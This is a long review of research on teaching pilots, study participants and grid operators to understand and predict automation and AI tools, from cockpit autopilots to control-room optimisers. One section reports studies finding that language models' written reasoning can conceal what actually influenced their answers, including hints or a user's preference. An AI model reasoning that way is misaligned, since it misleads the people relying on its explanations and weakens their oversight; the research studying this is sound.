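Explaining the principles behind the automation should also help pilots when they change aircraft, because some of that knowledge should transfer. Pilots who have learned only which buttons to press on one aircraft will have to start again on the next.

Casner's NASA study *Learning About Cockpit Automation* (2003) tested 16 pilots from professional flight schools. Eight read a textbook on cockpit automation and made five training flights in a small propeller aircraft with a satellite navigation computer, an autopilot and a flight director. The other eight had no automation training. All 16 then tried to operate a computer simulation of a jet airliner's automation, without instruction or a manual.

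The trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks without help, and the untrained pilots 54%. An untrained pilot could do some of the tasks by reading the labels, for example by pressing the button marked INDEX to find the index page. Casner found that the untrained pilots did well only on tasks with such clues, while the trained pilots did about equally well with or without them.

One of the hardest tasks was to leave the planned route and rejoin it on a particular course, which requires the pilot to arm a mode that engages later. The trained pilots succeeded 75% of the time and the untrained pilots 25%, though Casner gives these as the results for the whole test in another report from the same year. In an earlier study, slightly under 70% of airline pilots managed the same task just after a full course on the 737-300. The textbook had taught pilots to ask "Where am I going?" and "How am I going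 to get there?" One pilot was stuck for about half a minute, said the two questions aloud, and then quickly found the solution.

The trained pilots had little success with procedures that had no equivalent in the small aircraft. About half also had trouble setting up a constant-rate descent, even though most had mastered an almost identical procedure in training. Once given the first step, they could generally do the rest, so this may be another case of pilots not applying knowledge they have.

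Casner argued that the trained pilots must have been using general principles, since the knobs and procedures in the jet were different. That is plausible, but he compared training only with no training. The trained group had spent five flights practising with an autopilot, and a group that flew the same flights but studied a textbook of procedures might have done as well. The experiment supports starting automation training early, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from explaining the logic.

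Casner (2003), in *Teaching Cockpit Automation in the Classroom*, trained pilots with almost no practice. Eight flight instructors who had flown only piston-engined aircraft spent 18 hours in a classroom with a textbook and an overhead projector. They learned how a large jet's automation works and how to operate it. Each then flew one practice leg in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, followed by a test flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

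| Part of the simulator test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Carrying out controllers' instructions | 76% |
| Questions about active modes and targets | 96% |
| Questions about the aircraft's position | 90% |
| Questions about how the automation works | 88% |
| Questions about what the aircraft will do if the pilot makes no further input | 81% |

The prediction score in the last row comes closest to measuring whether a pilot is vulnerable to automation surprise, and it was the lowest of the four question scores. The pilots could nearly always name the current mode but needed help with about one prediction in five, even though they had just finished a course that emphasised prediction. The score is high for people who had never flown a jet, but there was no control group, and all eight pilots had just made a practice flight on the same route in the opposite direction.

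### Guided exploration

Sarter and Woods found that pilots can know a rule and still not use it when they need it. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of practice could help.

The researchers recruited 45 Dutch general aviation pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments but not qualified on any aircraft type that needs its own licence rating. They divided the pilots into three groups of 15 with similar ages, experience and reasoning scores. All the pilots had the same 15-minute lesson on how the autopilot works, then two hours of training in a full-motion simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft.

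The training alternated between normal use of the autopilot and five equipment failures. In one, the tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air was blocked, so the airspeed reading rose falsely as the aircraft climbed. Flight level change relies on airspeed and was no longer usable, but vertical speed mode still worked. Each pilot faced every failure twice, and the groups differed in what they knew the first time:

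- The control group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to diagnose the failure alone.
- The guided group also had to diagnose it, but received two hints.

The first hint came 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed down the possible causes. The second came near or after the end of the attempt and pointed towards a solution. In one scenario, the instructor first asked whether the pilot could find out the current heading, and later whether the pilot had looked at the other screen. Before the second attempt, all three groups learned the solution and could practise it.

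The test consisted of six flights with one failure each, four of them new. Pilots had to keep using the most advanced modes that still worked and then describe what had gone wrong. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accepted a diagnosis if the pilot named either the failed part or the function it had affected.

| Result | Guided | Unguided | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of failures diagnosed correctly | 74% | 51% | 49% |
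| Flights in which the pilot found the best modes (median) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Multiple-choice score (median) | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The guided group diagnosed failures better than both other groups by a statistically significant margin, but the differences in the other two rows were not significant. The guided pilots had therefore become better at using what they knew without scoring higher on a test of facts, so an airline that relied on a multiple-choice exam would have missed the improvement. They also did about as well on the new failures as on the five they had practised, which suggests that they had learned a way of reasoning and had not just memorised answers.

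The hints, rather than practice at diagnosis alone, seem to have made the difference. The unguided pilots also practised diagnosis, the skill being tested, but did hardly better than the control group, which had not practised it. An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, compared unguided exploration with ready-made answers in two groups of ten private pilots, and found no significant difference in how well they handled the test failures. The exploring pilots had solved only 42% of the training problems on their own, which he thought might be too few to learn from. When one of the practised failures came up again in the test, the autopilot automatically switched to the best remaining mode. Six of the ten exploring pilots switched away from it, compared with one of the ten given answers. The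 two experiments used the same simulator and the same training and test failures, so the earlier one isn't independent confirmation.

The solving times are harder to interpret, partly because of an error in the 2024 paper. It gives averages of 124.5 and 121.2 seconds for the two exploring groups but labels both figures as the unguided group's. Whichever figure belongs to which group, both groups were roughly half a minute faster than the control group, which averaged 152.1 seconds. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the unguided group's advantage over the control group was significant. Even that result may be misleading, because the averages exclude flights in which the pilot never found the answer. The unguided pilots solved slightly fewer of the problems, and a group can look faster if its hardest cases are left out.

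The median diagnosis scores (85.7%, 57.1% and 42.9%) are all sevenths, although the paper describes six test flights. The percentages may therefore not be fractions of those six flights, but this doesn't change the order of the groups.

All three groups had the same lesson on the autopilot's structure and eventually heard the same explanations of the failures. The experiment compares ways of practising with automation logic and can't show whether teaching that logic is worthwhile. All six test flights involved broken equipment, so the results are more relevant to working out what a damaged system can still do than to surprises from automation that is working properly. Van Leeuwen and colleagues add that two hours was too short for most of the pilots to become proficient. Some had trouble choosing a suitable mode even before anything failed.

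### What the experiments haven't tested

The experiments are reasonable evidence that an explanation helps people work out what to do, and that they need guided practice to apply it. But Kieras and Bovair isolated the effect of the explanation using a toy panel, while the experiments with pilots either lacked a suitable comparison group or gave everyone the explanation. A direct test would give two groups of pilots equal simulator time, teach one group procedures and the other procedures plus the automation's logic, and ask both to predict what the automation will do next.

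Such a test should include airline pilots. Casner taught aspiring professionals and flight instructors, and van Leeuwen and colleagues excluded pilots with a type rating because they had too much experience with automation. Beginners have less to unlearn. A captain who has believed for ten years that the altitude hold switch always works may not give up the idea after one lesson, but has enough experience to see at once why an exception matters.

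Pilots would also need a second test months later, because airline pilots typically go months between simulator sessions and a benefit that lasted only a few weeks would be of little use. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested their pilots on the same day as the training. Kieras and Bovair waited about a week, during which the advantage of the group given the explanation fell from 12 percentage points to 7. With about 40 people, that drop could be chance, but Javaux's theory would predict a drop.

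Nobody in these experiments measured whether training reduced surprises on real flights, which is the result an airline cares about most. This would be difficult but not impossible. Suppose pilots have about three surprises a year, as de Boer and Hurts estimated, and training prevents a quarter of them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an airline would have to follow roughly

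(1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 + 2.25) / (3 − 2.25)² ≈ 73 pilots

in each group for a year. This simple formula treats all pilots as equally likely to be surprised. They aren't, so a real trial would need more. If the airline counted only surprises serious enough to report, at about one every two years per pilot, the same formula gives about 440 pilots in each group. Training might also teach pilots to notice surprises they would otherwise have missed, which could make a successful course look like a failure if the airline relied on their reports. Data from flight recorders would help with this.

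### Training and poor design

Some automation is hard to learn because it is badly designed, and better training may hide a problem the manufacturer should fix. Van Leeuwen and colleagues themselves write that training should not compensate for bad design. Sherry and colleagues reported that many airlines had stopped trying to teach functions they considered too complex, and instead told pilots not to use them or taught only limited use.

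Casner's small-aircraft research shows what poor design can cost. He ran a second experiment with a navigation computer from another manufacturer, which was no more advanced than the first but less consistent. It sometimes required different procedures for the same task, and its displays could leave the pilot with few clues about the next step. Pilots who used it did significantly worse on the first two flights than those who had used the other computer. By the third flight, there was no significant difference. (The pilots came from two separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

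The pilots caught up after a few hours, but they did so by memorising workarounds that they may forget if they rarely need them. An airline that relies on such training has to keep repeating it unless the manufacturer corrects the inconsistencies in the design, which it has to do only once.

Mumaw replied in 2000 that airlines keep aircraft for decades, so a better cockpit reaches most pilots only after manufacturers have sold many new aircraft. He also recommended better interfaces, but argued that in the short term pilots needed training for the ones they already had. Boeing had an obvious interest in this argument, but it is hard to dispute for pilots who have to fly existing aircraft. It is a weaker justification for putting the same logic into aircraft designed since then.

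Manufacturers can also learn from a training program what to redesign. Sherry and colleagues added labels to their simulated controls because the same knob can do opposite things in different situations. If trainees need those labels to learn the autopilot, pilots might well benefit from having them in the cockpit.

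## Experiments on whether people can predict learned models

The courses tested on pilots all depended on someone knowing the automation's rules. An instructor teaching a learned model has to use other material, such as practice cases, partial explanations and records of past errors. Researchers have tested how well people can predict a model's behavior from each of these, mostly with students and online workers.

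Predicting what a model will do is a different skill from predicting when it will be wrong. An operator might foresee that an agent will propose opening a switch without realising that the proposal is bad, or might know that the agent does badly in storms without being able to predict what it will propose.

Researchers usually test the first skill by forward simulation, in which a person sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts how the output would differ if part of the input changed. Recent papers, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), apply the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers.

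### Learning a model's errors from feedback

The simplest way to learn about a model is to use it and see when it goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin advised online workers on whether each object was defective, and they decided whether to accept the advice. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which gave them the right answer but earned nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could only make money by learning when Marvin was wrong.

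In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Workers gradually learned which objects Marvin got wrong. One worker first stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, then separately learned not to trust it on small blue ones, and made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's bad decisions came in the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, or when the objects had more features.

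Random errors made the task harder. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never about the others, workers still improved over time. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the right decision stayed close to 50%.

Some of those workers may have understood more than their choices suggest. Even for someone who knew the rule perfectly, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside it was worth an average of only

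0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents in the simplest version. A cautious worker might reasonably have kept pressing "compute". The sample was also small and selected. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the quarter with the lowest scores to remove people who weren't trying, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

Real models' errors are more likely to resemble the hard version. Bansal and colleagues point out that a model may use information its user can't see, so two cases that look identical to the user can have different results. The altitude-capture autopilot caused pilots the same difficulty because its behaviour depended on a stored altitude that the displays never showed, though an engineer could at least identify that value.

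When a vendor retrains a model, what users have learned about it can also become out of date. In work including *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update that improves a model's overall accuracy can still make the person and the model perform worse together if it introduces errors where users have learned to trust the model. A grid operator might therefore need new training before a more accurate version of a tool is any safer to use.

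Knowing when a model fails can help people prevent the failure, as well as reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI players. One AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy away, so that the AI kept attacking. The paper reports that people with better mental models got better results with the AI, although some of them may have just been better at the game.

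People may also judge a model better if they can see the conditions it is working under. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), researchers reduced an AI adviser's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Participants who had information about the surrounding conditions were better at deciding when to agree with the adviser.

### Predicting a model from an explanation

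Learning from errors takes time because the errors have to happen first. An explanation could be faster, but it is hard to know whether an explanation of a real learned model is right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI's decisions.

Researchers showed 200 online participants a series of wavy lines. Each line contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the AI's decision. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. The four groups of participants saw heatmaps that differed in how much of the highlighted area covered the real peak or valley.

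| Overlap with the real feature | Average correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct barely helped. The difference between heatmaps that were 85% and 100% correct was too uncertain to interpret. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted most decisions correctly while others stayed close to chance. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%.

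The poor results with perfect heatmaps are more worrying, because a better explanation method couldn't have fixed them. The heatmap showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant one answer and a valley the other. An operator faces a similar problem when a grid tool highlights a heavily loaded line as its most important input, because they still have to know how the model responds to that load.

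Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanation matched their success only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A trainer who can't verify an explanation therefore shouldn't rely on trainees' reports that it helped.

Earlier experiments with real models also found small benefits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020; a different Bansal) tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then saw explanations and tried again.

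Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted the film-review model correctly 63% of the time and the income model 71%. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Only two results were statistically significant:

- LIME, which estimates how much each input pushed the output up or down, improved predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.
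- Explanations that compared a case with a typical example improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a similar margin.

Those were two of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. This calculation is inexact because the comparisons reused the same responses, but neither result is secure. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

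Hase and Bansal balanced their cases between the model's correct and incorrect answers, so students could not do well just by solving the task themselves. Otherwise, if a model were right 95% of the time, an expert who always knew the right answer could predict 95% of its outputs without understanding the model at all. A test for grid operators would need the same balance.

### Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent

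Explanations of single decisions may not be enough for people to predict an agent that plans ahead. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 students, none majoring in computer science, to predict an agent's decisions at 14 points in a simple strategy game. At each point the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, and students chose the area they expected it to attack before seeing its decision.

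The agent compared actions by estimating the future score from each one. The researchers had trained it to divide that estimate into six parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and points lost for damaging a friendly one. In symbols,

Q(*s*, *a*) = Q₁(*s*, *a*) + Q₂(*s*, *a*) + … + Q₆(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and each term is the expected score of one type. The agent chose the action with the highest total. Some students saw these parts as bars after each decision. Others saw heatmaps of the objects that affected the estimates, and the remaining two groups saw both or neither.

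Students who saw both the bars and the heatmaps described the agent significantly better at the end than those who saw neither. The bars and heatmaps also drew attention to different habits. Only eight students noticed that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting friendly forts, and all eight had seen the bars. Heatmaps were more useful for noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to lose.

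But no group became better at predicting the agent as the game went on. Success varied widely from one decision to the next, which could have hidden some learning over only 14 decisions. Still, even with explanations drawn from the agent's own calculations without approximation, the students learned to describe its goals but not to use them to predict what it would do next.

This resembles the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found in pilots. It also suggests that a grid operator could learn from such bars that an agent switches only when the predicted benefit is large, yet still fail to predict how the agent will respond to a particular overload.

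Other work gives little reason to expect heatmaps to solve this problem. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man-playing agent's behavior as well from ordinary screenshots as from heatmaps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) warns that researchers often interpret heatmaps with stories that no experiment could disprove, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. An instructor who taught such a story would give trainees an untested mental model.

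### When people can see the whole formula

Some learned models are simple enough for users to read the entire calculation, so experiments can test whether complete transparency is enough for people to predict a model's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

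The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its formula and predictions or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. All the models were linear, so the formula multiplied each input by a fixed number and added the results. The four groups with a model saw the same predicted prices for most of the apartments.

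People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output better than the other groups did. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's output. For ordinary apartments, everyone who had a model would have done better on average by accepting its price.

The researchers then tested people on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This apartment was imaginary and had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula estimated the selling price less accurately than those who saw only the model's answer, and people with no model were the most accurate.

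Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange layout. In a later experiment, they added a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In another, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. This comparison was between separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the test of the message.

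In these experiments, understanding the calculation helped people predict the output, but it didn't help them see when the calculation stopped making sense. To see that, they needed to notice that the case was unusual. A grid tool could likewise warn an operator when current conditions differ from those in its training data, even if nobody can explain its recommendation.

### How surrogate models can mislead

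When the formula is too complicated to read, a vendor may offer a surrogate model instead. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. If the outputs are numbers, such as demand forecasts, the vendor must decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same.

A surrogate can have high average fidelity but poor fidelity in the cases that matter most. Suppose a vendor compares a learned grid tool with its surrogate over 10,000 hours, of which 100 involve unusual stress, such as a storm with several lines out of service. The numbers below are illustrative.

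| Conditions | Hours | Fidelity | Hours in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 98% | 9,702 |
| Stressed | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.4% | 9,742 |

A trainee who learned this surrogate perfectly would predict the tool correctly in almost every routine hour, but would be wrong more often than right in the stressed hours, when a wrong prediction is most likely to matter. Practice in normal service wouldn't reveal the problem, because the surrogate would nearly always appear to work.

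The average could also lead the vendor to improve the wrong thing. Raising routine fidelity from 98% to 99% would add 99 hours of agreement, while fixing every disagreement in the stressed hours would add only 60. Vendors should therefore report fidelity separately for the conditions that operators find difficult. With only 100 stressed hours, the 40% would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Simulated emergencies could provide more cases if they resemble real ones.

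Two models can also agree for different reasons. Suppose low wind and high winter demand usually occur together in the test data. A surrogate might use the season while the original uses the wind. They would agree all winter but disagree on a calm day in July.

LIME, the method that helped Hase and Bansal's students with the income model, makes many small changes to one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs. This formula, called a local surrogate, describes the model near that case. An operator might use it to estimate how a slightly higher load would affect a recommendation, but would be guessing if they applied it to a different day with another line out of service.

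*Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes between a person's agreement with the AI and their agreement with the surrogate that explains it. A trainee who gives the surrogate's answer for an hour when the grid is under stress has learned what was taught but may still have predicted the tool wrongly, so exams should be scored against the tool's actual outputs.

### Teaching people where a model fails

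Operators might not need to predict every output if training can show them when to distrust the AI. Mozannar and colleagues tested such training in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). They assumed that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones, so they chose practice examples that represented areas where the AI was reliable or unreliable. About half of the trained participants correctly identified where the AI made mistakes, and their performance improved.

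Trainers can also describe the weak areas in words. Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), use the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For example, trainers could tell operators that a grid forecast often underestimates solar output when fog clears early. Operators can use this description without knowing what in the model causes the error.

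In a 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues combined the steps. They used software to find groups of errors, described each group in plain language and taught users the descriptions. After this training, people classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did not answer multiple-choice questions more accurately with help from GPT-3.5, a language model since replaced by newer ones.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argued that the second result might be due to what the researchers had measured, because someone may realise the AI is likely to be wrong but still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the same descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again.

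Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating the model's failures. The average improvement was large compared with the variation between them, and was greater among people without a graduate-level background in computer science. But the results differed sharply by subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
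| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants did worse on four of the 15 categories: anatomy and the last three in the table. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. A grid operator who learns that a tool is unreliable "in storms" would similarly have to judge whether strong wind without rain counts. Training should therefore include cases both inside and just outside each weak area.

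The 18 out of 20 result is limited evidence for teaching, because participants saw the same questions twice and no comparison group saw them twice without the lesson. Participants also improved from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure patterns they had learned, so some of the gain may have come from a general change in how they answered.

This kind of teaching also depends on errors that fall into patterns. Stringham and colleagues judge a pattern by two measures. Its coverage is the share of all the model's errors that it includes, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. For example, if a forecast makes 200 bad errors in a year and 60 of them come in 100 foggy mornings, fog has

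coverage = 60 / 200 = 30%

error ratio = 60 / 40 = 1.5

In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five groups of problems, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The researchers formed the groups from the problems' existing labels, and other groupings might capture more errors. But the comparison suggests that improving a model may leave trainers with fewer errors they can describe, while users become less used to checking for them.

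Software can miss patterns. Stringham and colleagues rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely different methods reproduced the known patterns. The best scores were typically around 4, but the method that had supplied the original lessons never scored above 3.25. Poor lessons could partly explain why teaching hadn't helped.

### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models often write out steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. It can be unfaithful without containing a false statement, for instance if it leaves out the fact that mattered most.

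In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They made small changes to questions, such as suggesting a wrong answer or rearranging the choices. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), these changes could alter the model's answer while its written reasoning gave no sign of their influence. Similarly, an operator who tells an assistant which line they would prefer to disconnect might get that plan back with a technical justification that never mentions their preference.

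Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They had the model answer without reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the model's answer, the written steps probably didn't determine that answer.

Newer models still have this problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models often used a hint without mentioning it. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models can keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. But it reports evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs the steps to solve the problem. An assistant's account of a long calculation may therefore deserve more confidence than its reasons for a quick recommendation.

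There is no single rate of unfaithfulness to teach operators. Summaries of even the early evidence conflict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* emphasises that larger models' reasoning may be less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes larger models as generally more faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the result also depends on the classifier used to decide whether an explanation acknowledges an influence.

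*Position* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which someone changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes accordingly. If a grid assistant says it recommended a switch because one line was overloaded, a trainer could reduce the load on that line and ask again. If the assistant still recommended the switch, then the stated reason was incomplete, or another reason was enough by itself. The trainer could then change a factor the assistant hadn't mentioned. Each test covers a particular explanation, so passing it would not guarantee that the next explanation was faithful.

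### Transparent automation and professional pilots

Most of these experiments used people with little at stake and no relevant job experience. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested professionals, but with automation that wasn't a learned model. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours.

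The pilots worked on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: tracking a target, watching warning lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. The automation estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate crossed a limit, the automation either suggested taking over a task, which the pilot could refuse, or took it over without asking. In the transparent version, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits. In the opaque version, pilots saw only the switches for each task. Each pilot tried all four combinations for ten minutes.

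The report concludes that transparency increased workload and that opaque displays helped pilots better understand the situation and predict what would happen next. It recommends opaque displays for demanding flights. But several of its averages run counter to these conclusions.

| Measure | Opaque, automatic | Opaque, pilot's choice | Transparent, automatic | Transparent, pilot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
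| Projection score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Comprehension score (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Pilots' workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Pilots scored much higher on projection and multitasking with the transparent display, and rated their workload about the same. Only comprehension was better with the opaque display. Swapped column labels can't explain the conflict, because switching them back would correct the projection result but reverse the comprehension result. Vogl and colleagues print multitasking efficiency as a negative number so that higher values mean more workload, which may have caused some of the confusion. Until someone resolves this, the study isn't good evidence for hiding information from operators.

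The evidence on who makes the change is more consistent, since comprehension was higher with both displays when pilots could choose. They may have understood more because they had to consider each change before accepting it. However, one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated, and people may remember their own choices more easily.

The projection questions also covered more than what the automation would do. One asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Engineers had written the automation's limits and its method for choosing a task, so even a clear result would mainly concern how much information about known rules to display.

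### From online workers to trained operators

Grid operators have months to learn a tool, but Baer and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 12 minutes. Some online participants also don't try very hard. Stringham and colleagues first tested their study on six online workers and got too many nonsensical answers. After rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses, and they recruited doctoral students and their friends instead. Low scores in online experiments may therefore underestimate what motivated professionals could learn.

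Other differences would make an operator's task harder. Marvin made many mistakes in a short time, and workers found out immediately. If a grid tool made ten recommendations per shift and 1% were bad, an operator would see a bad one every ten shifts on average. The operator might never learn that it was bad if the grid stayed within its limits anyway. Operators would discover any pattern very slowly through ordinary use, so trainers would have to collect the errors and present them together.

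Expertise could help or hurt operators who work with a learned model. Bansal et al. and Baer et al. deliberately chose tasks in which participants' existing knowledge was useless, but a grid operator knows which switching actions make physical sense and could reject some bad proposals without understanding the model. The same operator might also assume that the model relies on the same information an experienced person would, and be surprised when it doesn't. Only tests in which grid experts predict a grid model's errors can show which effect is stronger.

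The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how operators would perform. But experience can't make up for information missing from the screen, so that limit should apply to operators too.

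## Surveys, operator studies and training rules from grid control rooms

Researchers have run only a few studies of people who know the grid using tools built for it, and most had very few participants. The best-documented tool in a control room is an optimiser, while learned tools that recommend actions are mostly still in trials.

### Which tools have reached control rooms

Forecasts are the most established learned tools on the grid. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes forecasts of demand, wind and solar output as a notable success for machine learning that helps with scheduling power stations and pricing electricity. An operator can compare a demand forecast with actual demand a few hours later, so forecast errors are easier to see than the errors of a tool that recommends switching.

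Beyond forecasting, grid companies mostly describe experiments. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) summarises a meeting of six system operators, the organisations that run grids in places such as Texas, Australia and Great Britain, and most were still exploring AI. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, also wrote of "explorations" and "experimentation", and expected the technology's benefits to take time. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that machine learning can give Texas operators recommendations at critical moments, but it lists possible applications without showing which ones operators use.

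It is less clear whether control rooms use language-model assistants. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, has named one eGridGPT, but a laboratory can develop an assistant long before any control room relies on it. These accounts are one or two years old, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so some of the trials may have become products.

| Tool | Type | Status in these accounts |
|---|---|---|
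| Demand, wind and solar forecasts | Often learned | In regular use |
| GridOptions, at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT | Optimiser | In use in a control room |
| Assistants from AI4REALNET, a European research project | Mostly learned | Tested on simulated grids; integration at RTE planned for April 2026 |
| ACAT, which recommends responses to possible equipment failures | Neural network | Early prototype in 2022 |
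| eGridGPT | Language model | Research |

The one tool in the table that recommends actions in a working control room is therefore an optimiser.

### TenneT's operators and GridOptions

GridOptions helps operators deal with congestion, which occurs when more power flows through part of the grid than the equipment can safely carry. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to prevent overloads, mainly by switching at substations. The operator makes every decision and gives the switching instructions.

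An operator first chooses a forecast and looks at the "default strategy", which shows what would happen without further action. If some hours are congested, a more detailed table shows which lines or transformers are overloaded and by how much. The operator then adds the tool's alternative strategies, compares them in the same tables, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches each one would use.

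Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three of them later did broader tasks on their own and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

| Measure | Average score (0 to 100) | Operators |
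|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two others asked a question near the end about the substation drawings, and the remaining two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. If the researchers counted a task done with help as half a success, a score of 90 means operators needed help with about one task in five.

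The tasks tested whether an operator could find the right next step on the screen. That is useful to know before a company puts a tool into service, but an operator could score 100 without being able to predict which strategies GridOptions would propose. Sarter and Woods found that pilots who had learned their procedures as recipes had the same difficulty predicting their automation.

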